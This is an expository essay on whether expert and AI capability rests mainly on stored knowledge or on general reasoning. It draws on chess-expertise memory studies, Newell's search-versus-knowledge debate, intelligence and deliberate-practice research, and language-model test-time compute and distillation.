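# Whether advanced capability comes mainly from accumulated knowledge or general reasoning

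## What knowledge and reasoning mean, and how one replaces the other

People and machines solve hard problems using knowledge stored from earlier learning and reasoning about the problem in front of them. Psychologists took up the question of how much each contributes to advanced capability, meaning performance at or above the level of a human specialist, in the 1940s with studies of chess masters. AI researchers argued over it from the mid-1960s under the name "search versus knowledge". The answer now matters for practical decisions about AI. If a model's dangerous abilities consist mainly of stored facts, deleting the facts should remove the abilities, but a model that reasons well enough might regain them without the facts. A machine that could improve its own reasoning might also become more capable without waiting for new facts.

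### One problem, solved twice

A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off has 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them if each domino covers two adjacent squares?

One solver has seen the puzzle before and immediately says that dominoes can't cover the board. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. Another solver, who has never seen the puzzle, starts laying dominoes. Her best attempts all leave two squares bare. After several failures she notices that the two squares are always the same colour, wonders why, and half an hour later has the same proof.

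Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, discussed the puzzle in his address *The Knowledge Level* (1981). He argued that the task looks hopeless when described as a search through all the ways of laying dominoes, but becomes trivial when described as a count of black and white squares. He added that nobody had yet found a reasonable way to pose the problem of finding the good description to a program. A solver who remembers the puzzle does not have to find that description.

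Stored knowledge is anything kept from earlier learning and used without working it out again. It includes factual knowledge, meaning particulars about the world that one can't derive from other knowledge, such as a date or a name. It also includes procedural knowledge, meaning stored ways of doing something, such as a proof technique or a debugging routine. Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird's *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* treats memories of particular episodes as a separate kind, but they fit well enough under factual knowledge. General reasoning means applying procedures that work across many subjects, such as deduction, checking and breaking a problem into parts, when a problem comes up. Search is the part of reasoning that generates and tests candidate steps or solutions.

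Her half hour also gives her compiled search, which is knowledge that records the result of an earlier search and saves repeating it. Next time she will answer at once. Soar, a program its builders meant as an architecture for general intelligence, does this mechanically. It stores knowledge as if-then rules. When the rules fail to single out a next step, Soar sets up a subgoal and searches for whatever would settle the choice. When the search succeeds, Soar adds a rule that links the situation before the search to the outcome, so it can later do in one step what had taken many.

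### Where a technique stops being knowledge

The difference between the two solvers is less clear on a new problem. If the one who remembered the answer is asked whether 25 T-shaped tiles, each made of four squares, can cover a ten-by-ten board, she has no stored answer. But she remembers a technique, which is to colour the board like a chessboard and count the black squares. Each tile covers either one or three black squares, and the sum of 25 odd numbers is odd. The board has 50 black squares, so the tiles cannot cover it.

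She recalled the technique from memory, but she reasoned out that a T always covers an odd number of black squares, and she also reasoned out the step about adding odd numbers. A person can also remember the technique in a more general form, such as "look for a quantity that no legal move can change", which works in physics and programming as well as in tiling puzzles. "Assume the opposite and look for a contradiction" is more general still. People have to learn and remember all of these, as they do any procedure for general reasoning, but each applies to more subjects than the last and leaves more to work out once it has been recalled. Somewhere in that series people stop saying "she knows a trick" and start saying "she can reason", but no particular step marks the change.

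Researchers on language models face the same difficulty and treat the distinction as a matter of degree. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by how much a solver must transform information to reach an answer. Retrieval needs little or no transformation, while reasoning composes, compares, calculates or keeps track of changing states. Since most tasks need both, the paper places them on a continuum and labels each of its 24 test sets by whichever dominates. This convention is workable, but it means that a claim such as "this model succeeds by reasoning" is always about the proportion of reasoning to retrieval, and that using a stored method can count as either, depending on how much work is left for the solver.

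### The arithmetic of replacement

Knowledge and search can substitute for each other, at a rate we can calculate with simple arithmetic. In a game like chess where the player to move has 35 legal moves, looking ahead six moves, three by each side, gives 35⁶ lines of play, or about 1.8 billion. In general, a tree with *b* options per move and a depth of *d* moves has *b* to the power *d* lines.

Suppose the player knows the game well enough to see, in any position, which 3 of the 35 moves are worth considering. Looking six moves ahead now requires examining only 3^6, or 729, lines instead of 1.8 billion, which is about one in every 2.5 million. If the player still examines 1.8 billion lines, with 3 options per move, they can look about 19 moves ahead.

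Three is a realistic figure, since *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006) reports that master players narrow the choice to three or four plausible moves at each point. It also cites an estimate that moderately skilled players generate about four analysis moves a minute. At that pace even 729 lines would take three hours, and 1.8 billion would take more than 850 years. A person who plays chess well therefore cannot be relying mainly on search. But a master's knowledge does not eliminate search. An average master game lasts 76 single moves, and with four options at each move the full tree has 4^76 lines, a 46-digit number.

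This arithmetic overstates the benefit of knowledge because it assumes that the right move is always among the three kept. If the player's judgement keeps the right move 99 times in 100, independently at each move, the right line survives 19 moves with a probability of about 83 per cent. At 95 times in 100, the probability falls to 38 per cent. A deep search guided by slightly unreliable knowledge can therefore be worse than a shallow search that considers every move.

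The calculations also leave out the work of consulting knowledge, though a master has to find the relevant pattern among everything else in memory. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, answers that an intelligent system carries out two searches. The first is through the possibilities of the problem, which multiply at every step. The second is through the system's own memory, for something to guide the first. Memory is built in advance for fast access, so the work of looking something up need not multiply in the same way.

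*Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) points out that a player with perfect knowledge doesn't need to search, and that a player who can search everything doesn't need rules of thumb. Neither extreme is possible in any interesting game, so real programs combine some of each. Experiments on chess, checkers and Othello have since measured where programs fall between the two extremes.

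In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell later gave the two resources more general names, preparation and deliberation. Preparation is what a system has stored before a task arrives and can retrieve. Deliberation is the computation it does after the task arrives. Newell drew curves of equal performance along which a system can trade some preparation for more deliberation, or the reverse. These terms do not quite match knowledge and reasoning, because learning how to reason is also preparation. Someone who spends years on proof techniques, for example, is preparing to deliberate well.

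### Three questions that people run together

"Does capability come mainly from knowledge or from reasoning?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ for the same system.

The performance question is whether the system relies on knowledge or reasoning while it solves the problem. The solver who remembered the domino puzzle relied almost entirely on recall. The origin question is how the system acquired that ability. Her instant answer came from a search that somebody else once carried out and wrote down. The marginal question is whether more knowledge or better reasoning would improve performance more. A book of colouring arguments would help her little, but it would be a good deal of help to the solver who had to start from nothing.

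People often use evidence about one of these questions to answer another. A chess master's ability to see the right move at a glance is evidence on the performance question. It doesn't show that chess skill owes little to reasoning, because the master may have acquired the patterns through thousands of hours of slow analysis. Similarly, if an AI company gives its model more time to think and scores jump, the jump is evidence on the marginal question for that model at that moment. It doesn't show that the model's ability is mostly reasoning, because the extra thinking may have helped so much only because the model already held a great deal of knowledge.

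Newell thought AI research had settled search versus knowledge by 1980. Some researchers had announced a shift from search to knowledge, a view that builders of expert systems later made into a "knowledge principle". Newell observed that knowledge-rich programs still used search, except when the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge put in. He declared the issue moot because an intelligent system needs both. This seems right as an answer to the performance question, but it leaves open the marginal question, which is the one that matters to anyone deciding what to build, what to remove or what to expect next.

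A small example shows why arguments over what share of performance is due to knowledge and what share to reasoning tend to be hard to settle. Suppose performance is knowledge multiplied by reasoning, and a system's knowledge rises from 1 to 4 while its reasoning rises from 1 to 3. Performance rises from 1 to 12, a gain of 11 points. If knowledge rises first, it takes the product from 1 to 4 and accounts for 3 of those points, or 27 per cent. If reasoning rises first, knowledge then takes the product from 3 to 12 and accounts for 9 points, or 82 per cent. Averaging the two orders gives a single figure, but that figure is only a bookkeeping convention. Removing each ingredient in turn does not help either, since performance falls to zero both times.

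The marginal question has an answer here. Starting from 4 × 3, with knowledge at 4 and reasoning at 3, one more unit of knowledge gives 15 and one more unit of reasoning gives 16, so reasoning is the better buy if the two cost the same. If a unit of reasoning costs twice as much, the same money buys two units of knowledge and a score of 18, so knowledge is the better buy. The answer also changes as the system grows. At 4 × 6, another unit of knowledge adds 6 points and another unit of reasoning adds only 4. For a given starting point and given prices, an experimenter can find the answer by changing one ingredient while holding the other fixed.

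A game tree behaves a little like a product of knowledge and search, though real performance is surely not that simple. With 35 options per move, tripling the computation adds less than a third of a move of depth. With 3 options, it adds a whole move. Knowledge that narrows the options therefore replaces some of the search needed to reach a given depth, and makes the remaining search more productive. But more deliberation does not always help. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) cites psychological findings that people sometimes do worse when they have to spell out their reasoning, and describes a parallel in language models on certain tasks.

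### The minimum about language models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time. Its parameters are adjustable numbers, billions of them or more, and they hold everything the model has learned, including facts. Earlier research that Wang and colleagues review suggests that lower and middle layers of the network often support factual associations and upper layers are important for some multi-step and arithmetic work, though the separation is not strict.

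Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right continuation more likely. This stage supplies most of the facts and many procedures, since the text includes worked solutions and computer code. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks usually comes later. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Since a verdict of right or wrong contains few new facts about the world, the model probably learns mostly procedures at this stage, such as when to check a step or abandon an approach.

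Models trained this way write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and each step draws on the text already written. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to work on a problem, as opposed to the training compute used to build it. AI Engineer's *Reasoning and test time compute* says a model can use it to continue a calculation, try another approach, inspect a proposed answer, revise it, or stop. The model's parameters usually stay fixed throughout. In Newell's terms, then, all training is preparation, including the training that teaches a model to reason, and test-time compute is deliberation.

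Knowledge and reasoning can replace each other outside games too. Snell (2026), in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, credits the rapid advances of recent years to the massive scaling up of pretraining. Yet according to the online chapter *Test-time compute*, Snell and three co-authors found in 2024 that a small model that used its thinking time well could beat a model 14 times larger with the same total computation, on problems the small model could already solve some of the time. On problems it had almost no chance of solving, more thinking was a poor substitute for a better-trained model.

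Developers can also turn deliberation back into preparation through distillation, which trains one model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of another model or of a search procedure. If a large model needs thousands of words of trial and error to solve a type of problem, a small model trained on the finished solutions may learn to produce such solutions directly. The small model then holds compiled search, much as the domino solver did after her half hour, except that a different system did the searching.

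## What memory experiments show about human experts

Psychologists have studied expert knowledge more closely in chess than in any other field. Ratings measure players' skill precisely, and an experimenter can easily show, hide or shuffle a position. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) bases its account of mastery on the chunk, a familiar pattern that an expert holds in long-term memory and recognises as one unit. In its theory, the patterns a player recognises determine which moves she then searches.

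### From a pattern to a move

Suppose Black has castled, and the black king is on the back row behind three unmoved pawns. A beginner sees four separate pieces, while a master sees one chunk. She knows from this pattern that the king can't leave the back row, so a white rook that lands there may give mate. She imagines the rook check and notices that a black rook could capture it. She also recognizes the pattern of a single piece guarding a vital square, so she looks for a way to lure the black rook away. She is now thinking several moves ahead and has ignored nearly all the legal alternatives.

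*Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) explains how chunking theory accounts for these steps. A network of simple tests, each taking about a hundredth of a second, sorts what the player sees until it reaches a stored chunk. Short-term memory holds only about seven items, but each item can be a label for a chunk whose contents are in long-term memory. The chunk is also the "if" half of an if-then rule, much like the rules in Soar, and the "then" half is a move worth considering. The player imagines making that move, and the resulting position goes through the same tests, which call up more chunks and moves.

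### Grandmasters who looked no further ahead

The theory grew out of an odd result in de Groot's *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), the English edition of a Dutch book from 1946. De Groot, a psychologist and chess master, asked five grandmasters and five strong players below master level to think aloud while choosing a move in the same position. The grandmasters' deepest lines averaged 6.8 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and the weaker players' averaged 6.6. The grandmasters mentioned an average of 35 possible moves, and the weaker players 31. Yet four of the five grandmasters chose a move that would almost certainly have won, and none of the weaker players did.

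With only five people in each group, the comparison can't rule out that depth matters. Two grandmasters looked five moves ahead and one looked ten, while the weaker players ranged from three to ten, so a real difference of two or three moves could easily have gone unnoticed. But depth was clearly not enough. One weaker player thought for 22 minutes and looked ten moves ahead, as far as any grandmaster did, and still missed the win. De Groot concluded that grandmasters know almost at once what a position is about and where to look, so they calculate more relevant lines.

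### Five seconds at the board

De Groot reasoned that if the grandmasters' advantage came from stored experience, it should appear within seconds of their seeing a new position. In 1944 he showed four players positions from little-known master games, mostly for two to ten seconds, and asked them to reconstruct them. The strongest player was Max Euwe, a former world champion. According to Gobet, de Groot's grandmaster placed 93 per cent of the pieces correctly, while his weakest player placed barely 50 per cent.

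Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. After five seconds with a middle-game position of about 25 pieces, the master placed 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon shuffled the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage. His superior memory was therefore specific to boards that looked like chess. It did not depend on recognising particular games. In a further set of nine positions, he recognised the games that four came from, but he scored almost as well on the other five (79 per cent) as on those four (83 per cent).

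Chase and Simon timed the players as they put the pieces down, to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to defend each other, stand side by side or share a colour. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related in these ways little more often than by chance. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner.

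The master also recalled more chunks, nearly eight per position compared with five or six for the others. This did not fit the theory, which gave everyone the same short-term capacity. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, think this was partly because a player's hand can hold only a few pieces at once. Stopping to pick up more may have split large chunks into small ones. When players used a computer screen instead, masters and grandmasters produced chunks of up to 17 pieces.

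Chase and Simon's three players are a small sample for a theory of expertise. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, tested 25 rated players and 25 people who didn't know how the pieces moved. They identified chunks by looking for pieces that a person recalled together on two successive attempts, rather than by relying on pauses. Among the rated players, the size of a player's largest chunk tended to increase with rating, which agrees with Chase and Simon on the main point.

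### How many patterns a master knows

The usual estimate is that a chess master has memorised 50,000 chunks, or patterns of pieces. It comes from a 1973 simulation by Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin, who wrote a program that recognised stored patterns and extrapolated from its recall scores to a master's. Their range was 10,000 to 100,000. Dennis Holding, a psychologist and the theory's main critic, thought this far too high, because the same chunk could serve for White and Black, and for different parts of the board, if it recorded only how pieces relate to one another.

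Gobet and Simon tested this idea with mirror images in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* (1996). Swapping left and right on a chessboard preserves every attack and defence, and except where castling is involved, good moves remain good. A player who remembered only the relations between pieces should therefore find the reversed board as easy to recall as the original. Gobet and Simon first tested a program that had learned patterns in fixed locations from several thousand grandmaster positions. Its recall fell by about 11 percentage points when they reversed left and right. They then tested 25 players, whose recall fell by about 10 points on average, with masters falling from 77 per cent to 63 per cent.

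The close match suggests that much of what players store is tied to particular squares, which removes Holding's reason for a lower estimate. The match is weaker evidence for the figure of 50,000 chunks. In the simulation, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so doubling from 25,000 to 50,000 improved recall no more than doubling from 2,500 to 5,000. A small error in a master's recall score therefore produces a large error in the estimated number of chunks.

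Chunking theory allows about eight seconds to learn a chunk, and at that rate a person could store 50,000 chunks in 111 hours. But Simon and Chase estimated that high-level expertise requires about 10,000 hours of practice. Storing patterns can therefore account for only a small part of a master's practice. The rest presumably goes into encountering the patterns often enough and learning which moves and plans go with them.

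### Why experts still remember shuffled boards better

Chess experts recall random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks repeated for years that experts lose their whole advantage on random material. Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996) and found that the strongest group had done better than the weakest in all but one, Chase and Simon's. A player rated 400 points higher, roughly the distance from a good club player to a master, recalls about one more piece from a random board and about five more from a real one.

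Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, looked for the same effect outside chess. They combined 28 samples, totalling 903 people, from games, music, programming, sport and a few other fields. The mean correlation between expertise and recall of random material was .41, so expertise accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in recall. Studies with weak results often go unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to .29, or about 8 per cent of the variation. The effect was not statistically significant in sport alone, which had only three samples. But experts did better in 49 of the 55 experiments where Sala and Gobet could tell which group did better.

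This small advantage is evidence against two rival theories. According to one, experts perceive a scene as a whole instead of assembling it from parts. According to the other, they remember a high-level description, such as the name of an opening and the side with the initiative. Shuffling the pieces destroys both the whole and anything the description could refer to, so neither theory explains why experts still do better. Small patterns do explain it, because two pawns will sometimes land side by side by accident, and a player who knows more patterns will recognise more of these accidents. Gobet and Simon's program, which stored only chunks, also got slightly better at recalling random boards as it learned more chunks.

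Strong players may also know the geometry of the board better, such as which squares are a knight's move apart, and that could help them remember any arrangement of pieces. Experts may use large structures as well as small ones on real positions. So the random-board results make it hard to explain expert memory without small stored patterns, but they don't rule out other factors.

Michelene Chi also ruled out general memory capacity as the explanation for experts' recall, by comparing children with adults. In 1978 she tested six children, about ten years old on average, who played in chess tournaments, and six adults who knew the game but played it little. The children recalled 9.3 pieces from a briefly shown position and the adults 5.9, although the adults recalled more digits, 7.8 against 6.1. Knowledge of chess was enough to reverse the usual advantage of adults over children in that domain.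 Wolfgang Schneider and colleagues replicated the result in 1993, adding adult experts and child novices to separate the effect of age from that of chess knowledge.

### Templates and long-term working memory

Chess players can remember most of a position after a distraction. This conflicts with the original theory, which put the recognised chunks in short-term memory, where a distraction should erase them. In 1976 Neil Charness showed players a position, gave them 30 seconds of other work and then asked them to recall the position. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8 per cent, and even finding the best move in a different position did little harm. Masters can also recall four or five boards shown one after another, which is far more than short-term memory could hold if it were limited to seven small chunks.

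Gobet and Simon's answer was template theory. When a player repeatedly meets the same kind of position, a chunk can grow into a template, with a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and slots for details that vary, such as where a particular bishop stands or which plan suits the position. Filling a slot takes about one second, compared with eight seconds to learn a new chunk. A master who sees a standard opening can retrieve one template and quickly note how this position differs from the usual one, so she needs little more than five templates to remember five boards.

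Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch had proposed a more general solution in 1995, called long-term working memory. They held that experts learn to put new information straight into long-term memory and to attach cues for getting it back. One way is to prepare a retrieval structure in advance. People who memorise long lists, for example, often imagine walking through a familiar building and leaving one item in each room. A chess player's retrieval structure might be a mental board with 64 squares. The other way is to connect new information with knowledge the expert already has.

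Gobet argues that a player couldn't fill a mental board fast enough. Placing 32 pieces in five seconds allows about 0.16 seconds per piece, while the memory experts Ericsson studied needed at least a second per item. Masters can recall about 70 per cent of a position after seeing it for one second. Ericsson and Kintsch could reply that players store whole patterns on the mental board instead of single pieces, but then recall would depend mostly on recognising patterns. Gobet helped devise template theory and is not a neutral judge, though the point about speed is strong. Both theories give stored knowledge a larger role than Chase and Simon did, since experts use it to hold new information as well as to recognise old patterns.

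### Whether masters also search better

None of these experiments shows that chunks cause good play. Years of practice might improve a player's memory for positions and her play separately, and intelligence might help with both. Memory can also improve without making someone play much better. Gobet reports that he and Simon trained a player in a memory technique until he could recall up to nine boards at a time, with as many as 160 pieces in the right place, but the technique probably didn't make him a much better chess player. To show that chunks cause skill, an experimenter would have to teach them to some players without giving those players extra practice in analysis, and then see who won more games.

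Recall scores can't show where the patterns came from either. Chase and Simon believed that a master now perceives quickly what he once worked out by slow, conscious reasoning. De Groot thought that future masters build up their knowledge by constantly forming rules, testing them and refining them when they meet exceptions. If they are right, many of the patterns a master remembers are the stored results of earlier reasoning.

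Holding doubted that recognising patterns mattered so much during a game. He proposed that stronger players search more, judge the resulting positions better and know more in general, without needing to recognise specific chunks. In 1982 he and Robert Reynolds gave chess players partly random positions to memorise and then analyse. Stronger players remembered these positions no better than weaker players, but found better moves. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that skill consists of recognising what is on the board.

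Gobet and Simon replied that Holding had misread the theory. On their reading, players recognize patterns in every position they imagine, so familiar patterns may appear once the pieces start to move, even if the starting position contains few. This fairly describes what Chase and Simon wrote, but Gobet and Simon did not measure how many familiar patterns appeared in the players' analysis. Until someone does, Holding and Reynolds's result remains some evidence that stronger players are also better at working through unfamiliar positions.

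Holding was partly right about search depth. Later studies found that stronger players do search slightly deeper on average, though they don't consider more alternatives at each point. Gobet and Simon think that chunks can explain this too, because a player who thinks of good moves automatically can follow a line further. They also cite, against Holding, Pertti Saariluoma's finding that players often choose a familiar long route to checkmate when an unfamiliar shorter one is available. A player who relied mainly on search would be more likely to find the shorter one.

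Fast chess should help separate the effects of search and knowledge, since it cuts the time for search and leaves knowledge intact. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to count grandmasters' blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the program's choice. The same players made 5.02 blunders per thousand moves in classical games, with about three minutes per move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds per move. Chabris and Hearst took the increase as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had allowed. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that the players had lost more than five-sixths of their thinking time but made only 36.5 per cent more blunders, when a theory based on search would seem to predict a much larger increase.

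A player who considers three moves at each point and examines a sixth as many lines gives up only 1.6 moves of depth, which is a small loss even for someone who depends heavily on search. Counting blunders misses the small inaccuracies that decide many games between grandmasters. The data show that extra time helps players who already know a great deal, but they don't show how much of a grandmaster's strength comes from search.

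### Doctors and physicists

Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka expected to find a general skill of diagnosis when they studied physicians for *Medical Problem Solving* (1978). They watched doctors question actors playing patients, and compared doctors considered excellent diagnosticians by their colleagues with other doctors. Both groups worked in much the same way, forming a few hypotheses early and gathering information to test them. A doctor's success on one case did little to predict success on the next. If diagnosis depended mainly on a general method of reasoning, the same doctors should have done well on most cases. It seems more likely that each doctor did well on the diseases they knew. But chance affects the score on any single case, which alone would make scores on two cases agree poorly, so the result probably exaggerates how specific the skill is.

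In physics, knowledge helps people recognize what kind of problem they are facing. In 1981 Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort mechanics problems into groups. The undergraduates grouped problems by the objects involved, such as springs or sloping planes. The doctoral students grouped them by the principle that would solve them, so a spring problem and a sloping-plane problem could both count as conservation of energy. Their knowledge was more abstract than a chess player's chunks. In terms of the domino puzzle, they could see that a stored method applied to a new problem.

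Jill Larkin and her colleagues found a related difference in how novices and experts solve physics problems. Novices tended to start from the quantity the question asked for, look for an equation that contained it, and work backwards through the other unknowns. Experts usually worked forwards from the given quantities to the answer. Gobet notes that researchers take this as a sign of recognition, because an expert who immediately sees which equation fits the given facts doesn't need to plan backwards from the goal. But the problems came from textbooks, and an experienced physicist has solved hundreds like them. The experts may have been applying rules they had learned by searching for solutions to those earlier problems. A physicist facing an unfamiliar kind of problem would have no such rule and would have to search.

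## General ability, practice and transfer

Some people learn to recognise positions or choose the right equation much faster than others. Psychologists disagree about how much of the gap comes from general mental ability and how much from practice. Their evidence mainly concerns how experts acquired their knowledge.

### The general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Nearly all tests of mental ability show the same pattern, even tests as different as vocabulary and rotating shapes in one's head. Spearman summarised the pattern with a single score for each person, the general factor or *g*, which measures whatever the tests share. In a broad set of tests, *g* usually accounts for a little under half of the differences between people.

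Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor could come from many small, unrelated abilities rather than a single ability to reason. Suppose the mind has 100 independent abilities and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of about .50, even though no single ability is used in every test.

In the 1940s, Raymond Cattell divided general ability into fluid and crystallised ability. Fluid ability is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and psychologists often measure it by asking people to complete abstract patterns. Crystallised ability is the ability to use what one has already learned, and psychologists usually measure it with tests of vocabulary, comprehension and general information. The two correspond only roughly to general reasoning and stored knowledge, because a vocabulary test doesn't measure a chess master's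 knowledge of the game, and people can learn tricks for completing patterns.

In Cattell's investment theory, people build crystallised ability by using fluid ability to learn, and how much they build also depends on time, interest and teaching. Two equally able people will end up with very different knowledge if one practises law for ten years and the other repairs engines. The theory fits what happens with age, since scores on fluid tests start falling in early adulthood while vocabulary holds up for decades. Studies that follow the same people over time support it less well. Emilio Ferrer and John McArdle tested it in 2004 on 672 people between childhood and early adulthood. High fluid ability preceded gains in mathematics and academic knowledge, as the theory predicts, but not gains on the standard crystallised tests.

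### Intelligence and chess

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill correlated .24 with fluid ability and .22 with crystallised ability, so each accounted for only 5 or 6 per cent of the variance in skill. Numerical tests had the highest correlation with skill, at .35. Visual and spatial tests correlated only .13, though one might expect these abilities to matter most in chess.

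The tests of crystallised ability contained no chess, so the similar figures for fluid and crystallised ability don't mean that reasoning and knowledge matter equally in the game. Lane and Chang, in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, tested 79 players on their knowledge of chess. The players' scores correlated .67 with their memory for positions, and fluid ability explained a further 13 per cent of the differences in memory. Knowledge and reasoning both seem to matter, at least for remembering positions.

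Fluid ability correlated much more strongly with chess skill among young players (.32) than among adults (.11), and more strongly among unranked players (.32) than ranked ones (.14). This fits Anders Ericsson's argument that the skills experts acquire gradually take over from general ability, until ability no longer matters. But a correlation can also shrink because of which players remain in the sample.

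### Restriction of range

Suppose eight people take an ability test and score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. If they all took up chess, their later skill would be 3, 1, 4, 2, 7, 5, 8 and 6, in the same order, and ability and skill would correlate .76. If only the four highest scorers took up chess, their skill would be 7, 5, 8 and 6, and the correlation would be zero. A researcher who tested only those four players would see no sign that ability mattered, even though it made a large difference to each person's skill. Burgoyne made the same point to Medical Xpress (2016) about the best basketball players, among whom height has almost no correlation with points scored.

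Restriction of range probably doesn't explain the whole gap between ranked and unranked players. Ratings in the ranked samples had a standard deviation of 148 points, compared with the 200 assumed in the rating system, and the standard correction for this raises the correlation from .14 to only about .19. In the five studies that reported IQ, the players averaged about 120, but their scores varied almost as much as those of the general population.

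A bigger difficulty is that every adult sample consisted of ranked players, while most of the young players were unranked. The studies also measured skill by ratings in the ranked samples and almost always by short chess tests in the unranked ones. Age, skill and the method of measurement changed together, so Burgoyne and colleagues could not separate them. The results are consistent with knowledge gradually replacing fluid ability, but they are far from proving it.

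### How much practice explains

In 1993 Ericsson and two colleagues proposed that differences in expert performance come largely from deliberate practice, meaning activities specially designed to improve performance. The best young violinists in their study had practised alone for an average of about 10,000 hours by early adulthood, thousands more than the weaker players. Ericsson later wrote that IQ does not correlate with expert performance in fields such as chess, music, sport and medicine.

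Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, accept that nobody becomes an expert without training. They dispute that the amount of training explains who ends up better. Everyone could improve with practice while the people who practised most were still not the best. Macnamara and her colleagues had tested this on 88 studies in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014). After a later correction, the share of the differences in performance that practice explained was:

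| Field | Share explained by deliberate practice |
|---|---|
| Games | 24% |
| Music | 23% |
| Sports | 20% |
| Education | 5% |
| Professions | 1% |
| All fields together | 14% |

The figure for professions is probably low partly because Ericsson's definition leaves out ordinary work, where most professionals learn. Ericsson thought the other figures were too low as well. He rejected 87 of the 88 studies because the practice they recorded did not meet his criteria. According to *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, a reply from his side of the dispute, he and Kyle Harwell reanalysed the studies that met a stricter definition and found that practice explained over 50 per cent of the differences, after correcting for measurement error. A stricter definition is reasonable, since an hour of aimless play shouldn't count the same as an hour with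 a coach. But Hambrick and colleagues show that Ericsson had earlier cited several of the rejected studies, some of them his own, as evidence for deliberate practice.

Even the lower figures give practice a larger role in chess than general ability has, but they leave much of the difference in skill unexplained. Among 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, those who became masters reported needing between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice. Faulty memories and differences in coaching or starting age may account for some of this eightfold range. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a finding that players who took up chess by age 12 had a 24 per cent chance of reaching international level, compared with 2 per cent for those who started later. Some people probably also learn more from each hour, as investment theory predicts, but hours of practice alone can't show that.

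### Ability and knowledge at work

Studies of employees measure knowledge separately from practice, so researchers can examine how ability affects performance. In 1983 the psychologist John Hunter combined 14 studies with 3,264 people who had taken tests of general ability and job knowledge. Some had also done a work sample, a set of real job tasks performed under observation. He used path analysis, which tests whether a chain of causes could produce the observed correlations, and found that ability mainly affected job knowledge, which in turn affected performance. *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge, 1986) added experience to the model, using data on 1,474 people, and found that it also increased job knowledge.

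*A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents* (Ree, Carretta and Teachout, 1995) followed 3,428 officers through a 53-week pilot training course. Ability correlated .55 with what they learned in the middle part of the classroom training, and that knowledge correlated .56 with their early test flights. If ability helped them fly only by helping them learn, ability and flying should correlate at about .55 × .56, or .31. The actual correlation was .33. The full model had more steps but supported the same conclusion, since removing the direct link from ability to flying did not worsen its fit.

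Ree and colleagues also found that knowing about aviation before the course helped the officers in their first test flights but had almost no effect on how much they learned in class, which depended strongly on ability. Prior knowledge does not always help people learn more, at least when a course begins with the basics.

However, the pilots' classroom tests were poor measures of knowledge. Average scores were between 94 and 98 per cent, so the tests barely separated one officer from another, and the results depend on large statistical corrections for this narrow range. Military flying also follows detailed written procedures, which leave less room for reasoning than many civilian jobs. And path analysis assumes the direction of cause and effect, but pilots who fly well may find the classroom material easier to understand.

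### The dispute over job performance

For years the standard estimate of the correlation between general ability and job performance was .51, from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. It included a correction for restricted range, because employers don't hire everyone who applies. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that researchers had applied this correction to the wrong studies. If an employer hires the half of applicants who score highest on a test, the spread of scores falls to 60 per cent of what it was, and the correction raises the correlation by about two-thirds. But in about 80 per cent of studies, researchers tested people who already had the job. Employers had usually hired them by other means, such as interviews, which narrow the range of test scores much less, so the right correction is usually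 below 10 per cent.

Sackett and colleagues' revised estimate of the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance was .31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) found a correlation of only .22 in studies from this century. Tests of job knowledge had a higher correlation with performance, .40, according to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. We would expect this difference if ability helps mainly by increasing knowledge.

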